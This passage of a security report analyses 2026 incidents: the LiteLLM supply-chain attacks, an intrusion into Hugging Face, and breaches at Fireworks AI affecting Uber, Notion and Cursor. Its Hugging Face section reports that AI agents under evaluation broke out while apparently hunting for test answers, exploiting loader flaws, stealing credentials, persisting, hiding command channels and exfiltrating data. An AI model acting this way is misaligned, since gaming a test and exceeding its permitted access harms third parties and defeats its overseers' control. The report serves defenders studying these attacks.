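The quarantine didn't affect copies that people had already installed, and uninstalling LiteLLM didn't remove the background service. The attackers could also keep using the stolen credentials until their owners revoked them.

Datadog Security Labs advised treating every machine that installed either version as though all its credentials had been stolen, unless its owner could prove that the malicious code never ran. This includes credentials that the infected program could fetch from elsewhere. For example, if a build job holds one cloud key that opens a store of 60 passwords, the company would have to replace all 61 credentials.

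Datadog Security Labs recommended first replacing credentials that can publish software, control build pipelines, read shared passwords or create servers. A company also has to check any software it released from an infected pipeline, because the attackers might have used that pipeline to reach the company's customers. Important machines need rebuilding from clean copies, since the background service could have installed something that nobody has yet identified.

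Replacing a key means creating a new one and disabling the old one. Disabling the old key can interrupt programs that someone forgot to update, so it is tempting to leave it active for a while. But TeamPCP had already shown at Trivy how much damage a single forgotten token can do.

### Measured harm and estimates

The blog post *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* reports that LiteLLM normally gets over 95 million downloads a month. The malicious versions got 119,000, about an eighth of one percent of that figure. Neither number measures how many people the attack harmed. A pipeline may download a fresh copy for every build, so one company could account for hundreds of downloads, while a single download built into a container could reach many machines.

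In August, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that the attack may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of build pipelines, although the headline presents the exposure as certain. The pipeline figure is hard to reconcile with PyPI's download count, which is lower. It might include pipelines that got a copy from within their own company, or ones that could have installed the malicious versions but didn't.

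The often-repeated figure of 500,000 stolen credentials is a police estimate for the whole TeamPCP campaign. iTnews' *Two Aussies alleged to be "principal participants" of TeamPCP hacking group* reports the estimate as more than 500,000 credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data, with more than 1,000 organisations potentially compromised. Nobody has published LiteLLM's share. Some of the credentials may be duplicates or may have expired before anyone could use them, so the number of usable ones may be lower.

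The best-documented victims are the software makers. The attackers took over release channels at Aqua Security, Checkmarx, LiteLLM and Telnyx, and they renamed 44 of Aqua Security's internal code repositories to boast about it. It is much less clear how many companies were later broken into because of LiteLLM. A company may not know which of several compromised tools leaked a key, and it has little reason to announce a theft it can't trace.

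Australian police arrested two men from Western Australia, aged 21 and 23, on 26 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks*. The younger man faces eight charges, including dealing with at least $100,000 in proceeds of crime. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) learned his identity in June and had been in contact with him since. The police investigation began in April after tip-offs from security companies. Information Age reports that the tools involved "may have included" Trivy, Checkmarx's KICS scanner and LiteLLM. The charges are allegations, and the police have not publicly said which man, if either, carried out the LiteLLM attack.

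### The second compromise, October 2026

An unidentified attacker published another malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.107.0, on 21 October, two months after the arrests. This time LiteLLM's official release system built and signed the malicious package, so it would have passed a check that it came from LiteLLM.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a configuration file that LiteLLM accidentally made public on 27 May. The file contained the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. Staff quickly removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key.

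On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter the agent system. The agents needed to propose changes to code on GitHub, and someone had given them a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. A token limited to proposing changes would have been enough for the agents and far less useful to an attacker. The attacker used the owner's token to run build jobs that revealed more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers.

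LiteLLM had strengthened its release process after March. The attacker couldn't get approval for a change to the release system and had to use the owner's rights to override the restriction. A release also normally required approval from an account tied to a physical device in the company's office. LiteLLM had relaxed that rule the same week because it was publishing fixes more often than usual. Any two engineers could start and approve a release, and the attacker had two engineers' tokens. Wang points out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway, though this would have been more conspicuous.

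The malicious version was on PyPI from about 11:40 to 13:23 UTC. LiteLLM's official containers, which had been the safe choice in March, stayed available for almost another hour while staff woke the people who had access to the container registry.

Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen AWS credentials gave access to, a typical first step in LLMjacking. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a resulting breach.

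### What would have broken the chain

Specifying exact versions, or *pinning*, would have helped at two points. If LiteLLM's pipeline had pinned an earlier version of Trivy, it would not have fetched the malicious release. Customers who pinned LiteLLM were protected unless they had chosen one of the bad versions. But pinning a version number or tag may not be enough, because a tag can be moved to different code, as happened with Trivy. Pinning a hash is stricter, because altered code no longer matches it. PyPI recommends a *lock file*, which records the version and hash of every package a program needs, including those that other packages require.

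A matching hash doesn't show that the original file was safe. A developer who created a new lock file at noon on 24 March might have recorded the hash of a malicious LiteLLM version, and every later installation from that lock file would have used the same version. Having fewer dependencies also reduces the risk. When attackers published a malicious version of Mistral's Python package in May, LiteLLM was unaffected because it calls Mistral's API directly instead of using the package.

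Isolated build jobs would have kept Trivy away from the publishing credentials. A scanner needs to read the code, not release it. Dholakia writes in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* that, after March, LiteLLM moved scans and tests into separate environments and put releases in a different repository. With this setup, an attacker who compromises a scanner can still hide warnings or read private code, but can't simply take the publishing credentials.

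Short-lived publishing tokens would have protected the next step. A traditional PyPI token works from anywhere until someone revokes it. With *Trusted Publishers*, PyPI recognises a particular build process and gives it a token that soon expires. Had LiteLLM used this system in March, the attackers couldn't have stolen a permanent token and used it for their own upload. LiteLLM and Telnyx both adopted it afterwards. It works best when publishing runs in an isolated job, because malicious code inside the approved job could still request a token.

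None of these improvements protects users if the attacker controls the official release system, as in October. Even a signed record of where a package was built, which security standards increasingly call for, would have listed LiteLLM's real pipeline. Revoking the key in May and not giving an experimental tool owner rights would have been stronger protection in that case.

Waiting before installing new releases protects customers in both situations. PyPI suggests three days as an example. It blocked the March versions of LiteLLM in under three hours and the Telnyx versions, through an automatic quarantine, in under four. The October version was gone in less than two hours, so even a one-day wait would have avoided all of them. But waiting works only if someone finds the malicious code in the meantime. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from users, and some might have come later if everybody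 had waited. Researchers who scan new packages don't depend on users to install them first, but they may miss code that stays inactive for a few days.

### Waiting and patching

Delaying upgrades to avoid malicious releases also delays security fixes. After the March attack, LiteLLM recommended staying on 1.82.6 or earlier until it had verified a later release. Version 1.82.6 contained no malware, but a flaw in the code that checks API keys could let an attacker interfere with the gateway's database. LiteLLM fixed the flaw in 1.83.7. Customers who pinned 1.82.6 to avoid TeamPCP's malware and forgot to upgrade later remained exposed to it.

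Delays are also becoming riskier because attackers need less time to study a fix. An attacker can give an AI model the old and new code and ask what flaw the change repairs. LiteLLM (2026) now assumes that attacks begin when a fix is released, before the public warning. Zenity's decoys recorded attacks on one serious LiteLLM flaw within five days of its disclosure, so a customer who waited three days would have had at most two days to install the update before attacks began.

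PyPI therefore recommends combining a delay with a tool that checks for known flaws. Two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the delay for security updates by default. This should handle most fixes well, but a tool that relies on public warnings may act too late if attackers have already worked out the flaw from the release. A person can also override the delay for an urgent fix, preferably after checking what changed, and restrict access to the gateway until the update is installed.

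LiteLLM has tried releasing urgent fixes privately first. On 6 October it finished a fix for a flaw that could let a stranger become administrator of the gateway. The flaw affected only customers with an enterprise licence, so LiteLLM gave them the corrected version through a private registry and waited until 27 October to publish it. The delay was a week longer than planned because the company struggled to reach every customer and confirm they had updated. Engineers also had to build each release twice, and spent most of those three weeks on fixes for older versions.

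LiteLLM has since made the private registry permanent. In the October trial, waiting for the fix didn't put customers without an enterprise licence at risk, because the flaw didn't affect them. A future flaw may affect everyone, and users without access to the registry would then run vulnerable software while others already had the fix. Anyone with access could compare the fixed version with the vulnerable one and work out how to attack users still waiting for the fix.

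## The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026

Two years after Wiz's tests, an intruder got into Hugging Face's internal systems through an uploaded dataset. The intruder was a group of AI models that OpenAI was evaluating internally, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The models were apparently looking for the answers to the security test they were taking, and had inferred that Hugging Face might store them. In about 13 hours, they went from access to a single *worker*, a pod that processes datasets, to administrator rights on several Kubernetes clusters.

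Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew whose models were responsible. It published a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July, and OpenAI later published a technical report based on its own investigation. Both companies have an interest in how their role is seen, but their accounts agree on the main steps. There is also some outside evidence, because the agents left material in two public repositories. *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, by the security company HiddenLayer, catalogues 547 items in those repositories. HiddenLayer retrieved 510 of them, including largely intact stolen files.

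### Four and a half days

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions and sorted them into about 6,280 groups, according to the summary in Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The first took place at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July. An interactive replay of the attack, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact total as 17,613. The daily figures come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*:

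| Day | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Building a base and a command channel outside Hugging Face |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Entry and spread through the clusters |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network, stolen credentials, source code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, keeping access, cleaning up |

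The agents' base was a container belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. The customer had published a program that ran submitted code without requiring a login. Modal said its platform and tenant isolation had not been breached. Hugging Face later recovered the agents' logs from this container, so its count covers only what those logs and its own records preserved.

On the Saturday, several agents worked at once and together averaged one action every 11 seconds. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, counts 56 actions that moved data out, or 0.3% of the total.

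### Getting into a worker

Hugging Face opens uploaded datasets on its own machines, partly so that people can preview the first rows. A dataset can include settings that specify where the data is and how to load it. Someone outside the company can therefore write instructions that a production machine follows.

According to OpenAI, on 10 July one agent found 14 access tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed in a public dataset. The tokens gave the agents accounts from which they could upload files. Early the next morning, an agent uploaded a dataset in HDF5, a format for large tables of numbers. An HDF5 file can refer to data stored in a separate file, and this one pointed to files on the worker. The worker read them and returned their contents through Hugging Face's public API as if they were rows of data. The contents included the worker's source code and its environment variables,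 which contained production credentials.

Hatagale, who works for the security company SecureLayer7, writes that the agents first pointed a worker at the address of the cloud metadata service. Hugging Face's loader checked web addresses against a list of permitted ones and refused this one, but it did not apply the check to files on the worker's own disk.

The second flaw let the agents run code. A field in the settings was supposed to contain a number, but the worker processed its contents as a *template*, which is text containing instructions to be carried out before the text is used. OpenAI dates the first command to 16:07 UTC on 11 July, eleven and a half hours after the first file disclosure. The agents eventually ran code on 41 workers.

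Hugging Face's first disclosure described both flaws as ways of running code, but the later timeline corrected this. The correction matters to defenders because a monitor that looks for unexpected programs on a worker would have missed an attack that used the first flaw.

The worker had more permission than it needed because it could access production credentials while opening strangers' files. Hugging Face could have prevented the entry by refusing references to local files and never evaluating instructions in a data field. Running the loader in an isolated environment without credentials would have offered broader protection, since it also limits the damage from undiscovered flaws.

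### From the worker to the machine

The worker could reach its node's metadata service, as Wiz's malicious model had in 2024. An agent took the node's temporary credentials from it and used them to sign in to the Kubernetes control plane as the node. Hatagale points out that pods usually have this access because nobody removed it.

Blocking pods from the metadata service would have stopped this step, and Hugging Face has since done so for all its workloads. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, an analysis drafted with AI and reviewed by a person, warns that the hop limit Wiz recommended in 2024 doesn't cover pods that share the machine's own network connection. Some storage software needs the metadata service, so an operator should try blocking access on a test cluster first.

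A node's identity gives fairly limited access by itself. One agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.6, obtained a node's identity from a different worker. It could read information about its own node and pod, but the control plane denied its requests for the cluster's secrets.

Another agent got further by asking the control plane for tokens belonging to other service accounts, including the one for the *storage driver*, the program that connects disks to pods. Nodes need this documented function to supply tokens to the programs they run. The tokens were valid for 24 hours. Since version 1.33, Kubernetes has by default restricted which services such a token can be used with, but according to trackr.live, this very likely would not have blocked the request. Nodes may still request tokens for the control plane, because almost every pod has one.

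The storage driver's role allowed it to create pods anywhere in the cluster, which it should not need to do to connect disks. With a narrower role, its tokens would have been much less useful to an attacker.

The agent used this right to start a *privileged* pod, one with nearly all the powers of the machine's administrator, and gave it access to the machine's files. According to noze, the agent had administrator control of the node by 19:53. It did not need to exploit a bug to escape its container, because the control plane had approved all its requests. The agent then set up copies on eleven nodes. The copies could restore each other, so deleting the pods alone would not have removed the agent.

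Kubernetes can check every new pod against a set of rules before starting it, a step called *admission control*. Hugging Face had no rule that rejected privileged pods with access to the machine's files. Such a rule would have stopped this part of the attack even though the storage driver had a broad role. However, some system software, often including storage drivers, needs privileged pods, so operators have to make exceptions. An intruder who can create pods anywhere may be able to create one where an exception applies, so the rule and a narrower role for the driver work better together than either does alone.

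### From one cluster to several

The agents then read the cluster's secrets. One secret contained 136 keys, including a key to Hugging Face's virtual private network (VPN) and the credential for an internal *connector*, a tool that manages access to the clusters. Kubernetes grants access to a secret as a whole, so a program that needs one of the 136 keys can also read the other 135. Splitting the secret by service, and letting each service read only its own part, would have limited what a single read revealed.

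Encrypting the secrets on disk would not have helped. As trackr.live explains, the control plane decrypts a secret for anyone with permission to read it, and the agents had that permission.

The connector used the same credential on several clusters, and Hugging Face had mistakenly put the connector's account in Kubernetes' built-in superuser group. When an agent used the credential, it became administrator of two clusters within one second. This happened at 22:43 on 11 July according to noze, and closer to midnight according to OpenAI. OpenAI also describes the access more narrowly, as administrator-equivalent in one cluster and a privileged pod in another. In either version, a separate credential for each cluster, with only the rights the connector needed, would have confined the intruder to the cluster it was already in or forced it to find another way out.

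Both Hatagale and OpenAI say the intruder took about 13 hours to get from the first worker to several clusters. Counting from OpenAI's time for the first command, that period ended at about 5 a.m. on 12 July, after agents had created pods in two more clusters. The intruder became an administrator much sooner, taking 3 hours 46 minutes to gain control of a node and, by noze's clock, about six and a half hours to gain control of a cluster.

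The stolen credentials also included the private key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens. An agent with such a key can issue its own tokens, and the logs of the system that normally issues them contain no record of the theft. OpenAI reports that agents used a forged token to download a private 731 MB file from a user's account. Hugging Face could have kept the key in a *key-management service*, which signs tokens without revealing the key. But trackr.live notes that an intruder with permission to use that service could have it sign false tokens, so another program has to check each token's contents before the service signs it.

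The agents used the VPN key to join Hugging Face's internal network and download four private code repositories. noze says they reached 181 devices on that network, while Hatagale takes 181 as the number of times they joined it. Hatagale's version seems more plausible, since the agents worked from short-lived environments and each new one would have had to join separately.

### How the agents kept in touch with the workers

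An intruder normally sends commands from its own server, which defenders can identify and block. These agents instead used public services, including text-sharing sites, more than a hundred single-use addresses on a service that records web requests, and datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI describes a program on the compromised workers that checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds and uploaded the results there.

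Security software that blocks addresses with a bad reputation would have let all this traffic through. A rule allowing workers to contact only the addresses they need would have closed most of the channels, but probably not the one through datasets, because a dataset worker has to reach Hugging Face's own service. To close that channel, Hugging Face would have had to stop workers from writing to datasets they were not processing.

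### What the intruder took

Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection with two security tests, ExploitGym and CyberGym. The only customer records they read concerned search queries sent to the dataset service. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. It also checked its published containers and packages and found them unaltered.

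The agents took much more belonging to Hugging Face itself. OpenAI's list includes credentials for databases, several cloud accounts, the internal messaging service and the code repositories, along with dozens of keys for outside services. The agents also read an internal database. According to noze, they did not write to it, and network records rule out a bulk copy.

Hugging Face and OpenAI give different accounts of what happened to the source code. According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes or branches (separate working copies of the code). OpenAI says the agents changed a private repository, proposed merging the change and triggered an automatic build that sent out a signal. Someone then closed the proposal and deleted the branch before anything was released. The accounts are compatible if Hugging Face was describing what remained afterwards. According to trackr.live,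 Hugging Face's build system blocked altered build scripts from running, so a control that checked the action itself worked even though the agents had a valid credential.

An intruder with the same access could have done far more damage. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that the agents had made every destructive request to the cloud in a mode that only simulates the result. Another intruder with control of a node might have wanted to encrypt model files, as the ENCFORGE ransomware from the same month does. The limited damage is therefore weak evidence that Hugging Face's defences would have contained a hostile attacker.

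Some of the stolen material also became easier for others to find. OpenAI says agents copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. The agents encrypted a private archive before uploading it to a public dataset, but HiddenLayer's collection shows that outsiders could retrieve at least some stolen files in readable form.

### The repairs

Hugging Face closed both flaws in the dataset loader and rebuilt the compromised clusters from scratch. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) also lists these changes:

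- The connector has a separate credential for each cluster and no longer gives a single client the full list of clusters.
- Hugging Face replaced its tokens, passwords and signing keys, even for clusters the agents had not directly accessed.
- Where possible, programs now prove their identity with short-lived credentials instead of stored keys.
- New alarms respond to tokens used from unexpected places.

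Hugging Face also introduced stricter admission controls and advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

Forged tokens can keep working for hours after an operator replaces the signing key, because services that check tokens often keep a copy of the old public key. According to trackr.live, a forged token works until the service drops the old key or the token expires, whichever comes first. Operators need to find out before an incident how long each service keeps its copy, since few will have time to do so during one.

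### Why nobody was woken up

Hugging Face's monitoring detected the attack when a language model that sorts security alerts linked warnings from several systems as signs of an intrusion. But the system did not give the alert a high enough priority to page an engineer, and the busiest part of the attack fell on a Saturday.

The delay probably mattered a great deal. If an engineer had responded within an hour of the first command, the intruder would still have been almost three hours away from controlling a node. The agents' last recorded action came 46 hours after that command, once the security team had shut down the dataset loader and cut off network access. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day of the week.

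Paging someone for every suspicious event wouldn't work, because much of what the agents did looks like normal activity. For example, nodes request service-account tokens all day, and according to trackr.live, engineers would probably silence an alarm that reports each request. The site suggests an alarm for nodes that request tokens for programs they aren't running. This alarm would go off much less often, but it could miss the theft of a storage driver's token, since storage drivers often run on every node. Sequences of events are more revealing, because a program that lists its own permissions, requests another program's token and then creates a privileged pod is probably hostile, even if each step is allowed.

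Hatagale suggests using Hugging Face's replay to test alarms. A company could run the recorded actions through its own monitoring, note which one first triggers a page to staff, and check that a normal dataset job doesn't trigger one. This would be useful, but a company that tuned its alarms too closely to this attack might miss one that took a different path.

### When hosted models refused to help

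The investigators had more than 17,000 events to read, many of them encoded. They used AI agents to reconstruct the timeline, work out which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from false trails. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days.

It first tried leading models through commercial APIs. The investigators had to submit real attack commands and malicious programs, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests. noze identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. A request to explain how a malicious program works looks much the same whether it comes from a victim or from someone who wants to reuse the program. SemiAnalysis's testers had run into similar refusals while examining GPU clouds.

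Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The model helped recover the key the agents had used to scramble stolen data. An ordinary search of the logs had found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators could read with the key. Replacing only the credentials found by that search would have left most of the stolen ones working.

Running the model in-house also kept the attack data and the stolen credentials off other companies' servers. Hugging Face recommends choosing and testing such a model before an incident, which is sensible advice for a company with its own GPUs. A company without them might have to rent some in a hurry and copy sensitive logs to a provider it has not had time to check.

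The refusals hindered only the defenders, because OpenAI had switched off or reduced its models' safeguards for the evaluation. Even so, Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. If a model helped anyone who claimed to be investigating an attack, attackers would make the same claim. AI companies could vet security teams in advance and give them fuller access, but this would help only victims who had applied before the attack.

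### A new kind of attack or ordinary mistakes

Hugging Face concludes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, quoted in Willison (2026), that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". Agents can test more paths, replace failed ones faster and leave more evidence to sort through. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. It stresses that the agents shared what they found, so one agent's discovery became the starting point for others.

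Many security specialists see mostly familiar mistakes in the intrusion. *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face* (Cardiet, 2026) describes a chain of "familiar primitives", and Elastic says that its existing detection rules look for this type of behaviour. Elastic and Vectra AI, where Cardiet works, both sell detection products, so they have a reason to present the attack as something their customers can already handle. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) also calls the intrusion an operational failure, but mainly criticises OpenAI's test environment.

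The details of the spread support this view. After the agents entered the worker, nearly every step used a credential that Hugging Face's systems were built to accept or a right those systems had already granted. trackr.live calls speed "the smaller half" of the finding, because a person with the connector's credential could have taken over the same clusters within a morning. Thirteen hours isn't extraordinarily fast either. In May, the agent that Sysdig recorded moved from a notebook to an internal database in under an hour.

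Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) says the entry required no sophisticated exploit, but it is harder to dismiss as an ordinary mistake because the agents had to find the flaws in the loader themselves. They found two that let them in, and a third technique that returned a small part of a worker's memory. A skilled person could have found these too, though probably not while also trying thousands of other things.

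Persistence seems more important than speed here. Suppose a network offers many possible paths, each with an independent 1% chance of working. An attacker who tries 20 of them succeeds 18% of the time, while one who tries 500 succeeds more than 99% of the time. Real paths are not independent, since one good control can block hundreds of them, but the example shows why a persistent attacker may find a weakness that attackers used to overlook. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* adds that the agents changed routes and rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed a path.

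Ordinary mistakes therefore explain how far the intruder got, and the agents' persistence helps explain how it found so many of them in one weekend. Human attackers and agents call for the same repairs, but agents change which ones are urgent. A company facing human attackers could reasonably wait until next quarter to narrow a broad storage role if it thought few people would ever discover it. Waiting is much riskier with agents that keep trying after thousands of failures, particularly if weekend alerts don't page anyone.

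## The Fireworks AI breaches of October 2026 and their customers

In October 2026, intruders twice got into the systems of Fireworks AI, an inference provider. Uber, the workspace software company Notion and the coding tool company Cursor all lost data and traced the losses to Fireworks. A company that has given data or keys to a supplier must find out about a break-in at the supplier before it can respond, whereas Hugging Face could start replacing its stolen credentials as soon as it understood the intrusion.

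### What customers entrusted to Fireworks

Fireworks runs open models for other companies and helps them train their own versions. In a July funding announcement, Fireworks (2026) said it handles more than 40 trillion tokens a day and that Uber is among the companies that use it to train and serve custom models. Fireworks has over 10,000 customers, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

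A customer that only wants answers sends Fireworks prompts and receives text. To train a model, the customer must also provide a dataset, either by uploading it or by giving Fireworks a key to the customer's own cloud storage. Testing often requires more keys. An *evaluation job* gives a model a set of tasks and scores the results, and it may have to call a database or a second model that grades the answers. Customers stored the keys for these jobs with Fireworks, and the jobs received them as environment variables. Anyone who could read those variables could get into systems that Fireworks didn't run.

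### The two incidents

On 6 October, Fireworks found that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. In its first bulletin, summarised in *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the company said the intruder had reached the environment variables of evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. Fireworks had no evidence at that point of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic.

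Fireworks hired Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and on 9 November it reported a larger theft. The intruder had also reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, secrets, datasets and "incomplete models". The last phrase could mean models still in training or files with parts missing. The difference matters to the customers who owned them, because a model saved halfway through training may work fairly well, while one that lacks several layers is nearly useless. Fireworks has not said how the intruder got the internal credentials.

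The second incident began on 23 October with a security breach at a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day, the intruder used the provider to reach those machines and run an "unauthorized workload that led to additional customer data impact", according to Fireworks' statement in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, whose report Claims Journal carried, that the breach included tens of thousands of files, some with customer data.

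Engineers try out new software on development machines, often under looser rules than on the machines that serve customers. If Fireworks had kept only artificial test data on its development machines, it could still have lost computing time and internal files in the breach, but those machines would have held no customer data to steal.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026), Fireworks says it found no impact on its Inference, Training SDK and Nexus products and doesn't store payment card numbers. The finding fits the customers' accounts, in which intruders took stored data and keys but did not intercept live requests. David therefore argues that a provider's promise of "zero data retention" doesn't show how safe a customer is. Such a promise usually covers prompts and answers, but a customer may also have given the provider datasets and keys that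 it keeps for months.

### Uber's driving licences

Uber had built a cloud environment for Fireworks to use. According to Uber's notice to the Iowa attorney general, someone signed in with Fireworks' credentials on 7 October and took images of driving licences, along with names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers (described in *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses*, Lilly, 2026). Fireworks warned Uber on 9 October, and Uber cut its connections. On 13 October, Uber established that the intruder had reached its data (*Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen In Data Breach*, Reuters, 2026).

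*Uber drivers’ licence data stolen in Fireworks AI hack* (Stan, 2026) gives a first count of 7,870 people affected, based on filings in Massachusetts, South Carolina and Rhode Island. The full number is about 19 times as high. Uber told Oregon's attorney general that it had notified 149,346 people, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Uber Says Hackers Stole Info On Nearly 150K Driver's Licenses* (2026).

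The theft happened the day after Fireworks found the misuse. Disabling the credentials for Uber's environment on 6 October would have prevented the theft, but Fireworks may not yet have known which credentials the intruder had. In that situation, a supplier can disable all credentials, which interrupts its customers' work, or leave some active while it investigates. It can also warn all its customers at once, so that each can decide whether to close its own side of the connection.

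Uber had alarms for unauthorised access to the environment, but none went off, because the credentials were valid. A better alarm would compare each session with the supplier's usual behaviour, such as the network address it connects from and the number of files it reads in an hour. The number of files is a poor signal if the supplier regularly copies a whole dataset to train a model, because a theft would look much the same.

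Stan notes that it is unclear why an inference provider had access to driving licences. Uber may have been training or testing a model that reads them, though neither company has confirmed this. That would fit Fireworks' description of Uber as a customer with custom models.

### Notion's chat transcripts

Notion ran open models on Fireworks inside its own product. It also had Fireworks sort its customers' AI chats into categories for a feature called Insights, which showed customers how they were using AI. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) gives this sequence:

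| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 November | Fireworks reports the theft of a small dataset, which turns out to hold artificial test data |
| 3 November | Notion disconnects its systems from Fireworks |
| 4 November | Notion deletes all its data at Fireworks |
| 6 November | Fireworks warns that the intruders may have reached customer data |
| 8 November | Fireworks confirms which dataset they reached, and Notion finds chat transcripts in it |
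| 9 November | Notion contacts the customers concerned |

Notion says the incident affected fewer than 1% of its workspaces. Deleting the data on 4 November protected it from later thefts but could not recover what the intruders had already copied. Fireworks gave Notion the dataset four days later, so at least one copy had survived the deletion, perhaps because investigators had kept it as evidence.

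Notion calls most of the transcripts "unattributable", meaning that no label showed who wrote them or which workspace they came from. Their text could still identify people, because someone who asks an AI assistant to improve a letter may paste in names, salaries or a home address. Notion therefore advises affected customers to replace any passwords or keys they typed into a chat. The transcripts did not include the results of *tool calls*, such as documents the assistant had looked up, which probably kept some of the customers' most sensitive material out of the breach.

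Notion does not say which of the two incidents led to the loss. The second seems somewhat more likely, since Fireworks told Uber about the first within three days and did not contact Notion until November. But investigators were still finding new losses from the first incident in November.

### From Cursor's stored records to an altered extension

The theft of Cursor's data took more steps. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage area containing *traces*, records of what coding agents had read, written and done for users. An attacker got the key and copied data from the storage area. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* says that most of the stored traces dated from 2025 and that all came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, so Cursor was allowed to train models on them.

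The key was read-only, so the attacker couldn't change anything there. But a few traces contained working credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. Agents often come across credentials, for example when a developer pastes a key into a chat or a settings file contains one. Fewer than 0.01% of Cursor's customers had API credentials in the stolen traces.

That was enough for the attacker to get into several online tools that Cursor's staff used. Some of the credentials may have come from staff who used Cursor for their own work, though the company doesn't say whose they were. In the tools, the attacker found archived source code, customer-support emails and more credentials that users had sent to the support team.

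The attacker used one credential stolen from an internal system to change files in a *cache*, a store of ready copies that Cursor used to deliver extensions for its code editor. On 29 October, the attacker replaced copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension with altered ones. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the altered copies were available from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, and at most 5,000 users received one.

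The altered extension tried to give the attacker lasting remote access to the user's machine. This mostly failed because the code contained errors and needed administrator rights that it rarely had. It still left files that uninstalling the extension did not remove, and it sent the attacker a description of the machine, including the names of environment variables but not their values. These names often reveal which services a machine has keys for, so they could have helped the attacker choose machines to attack again.

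Cursor copies its extensions from a public registry called Open VSX, which never contained the altered versions. If the editor had compared each download with a hash published by the registry, it would have rejected the altered ones. The editor itself was better protected because Cursor releases it from a separate code-hosting system, which the attacker never reached. The keys for signing releases also stayed safe.

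Cursor's own monitoring detected the attacker, and Cursor then disabled Fireworks' key. It last saw and blocked the attacker's activity on 1 November. Cursor's account gives no date for the theft. If an intruder took the key in the first incident, the key may have kept working for weeks after Fireworks learned of that incident. Cursor has since moved all its inference to other providers.

### What each company granted and what the work required

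Each company in this chain gave the next some access, and most gave more than the work seems to have required. The last column below is partly guesswork because the companies have described their projects only briefly.

| Who trusted whom | What they granted | What the work required |
|---|---|---|
| Customers trusted Fireworks' evaluation jobs | API keys within reach of Fireworks' internal credentials | Keys that only the customer's own job could read |
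| Uber trusted Fireworks | Licence images and personal details of at least 149,346 people | Unknown, but perhaps a much smaller sample |
| Notion trusted Fireworks | Full chat transcripts | The text of each chat, until Fireworks had sorted it |
| Cursor trusted Fireworks | Agent traces, a few with working credentials | The same traces without credentials |
| Cursor trusted an internal system | A credential that could replace extensions | Possibly none, if only the update program needs to change the cache |
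| Fireworks trusted its cloud provider | Development machines with customer data | Development machines with artificial data |

The read-only key shows that a permission's risk is hard to judge from its name. Reading nearly all of the old agent records was probably harmless, but a single credential in a trace can carry more rights than the key that opened the storage area. Cursor therefore could not limit the damage by restricting Fireworks' key to reading. It would have had to find and remove every credential in the traces first, and programs that search for credentials recognise common formats well but often miss an ordinary password in the middle of a sentence.

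After the attack, Cursor also limited the network locations from which its credentials work, where its suppliers allowed it, so that stolen credentials fail anywhere else. This doesn't help if the thief controls a machine inside the supplier's network, as the intruder did at Fireworks on 24 October, so the credentials still need narrower permissions as well.

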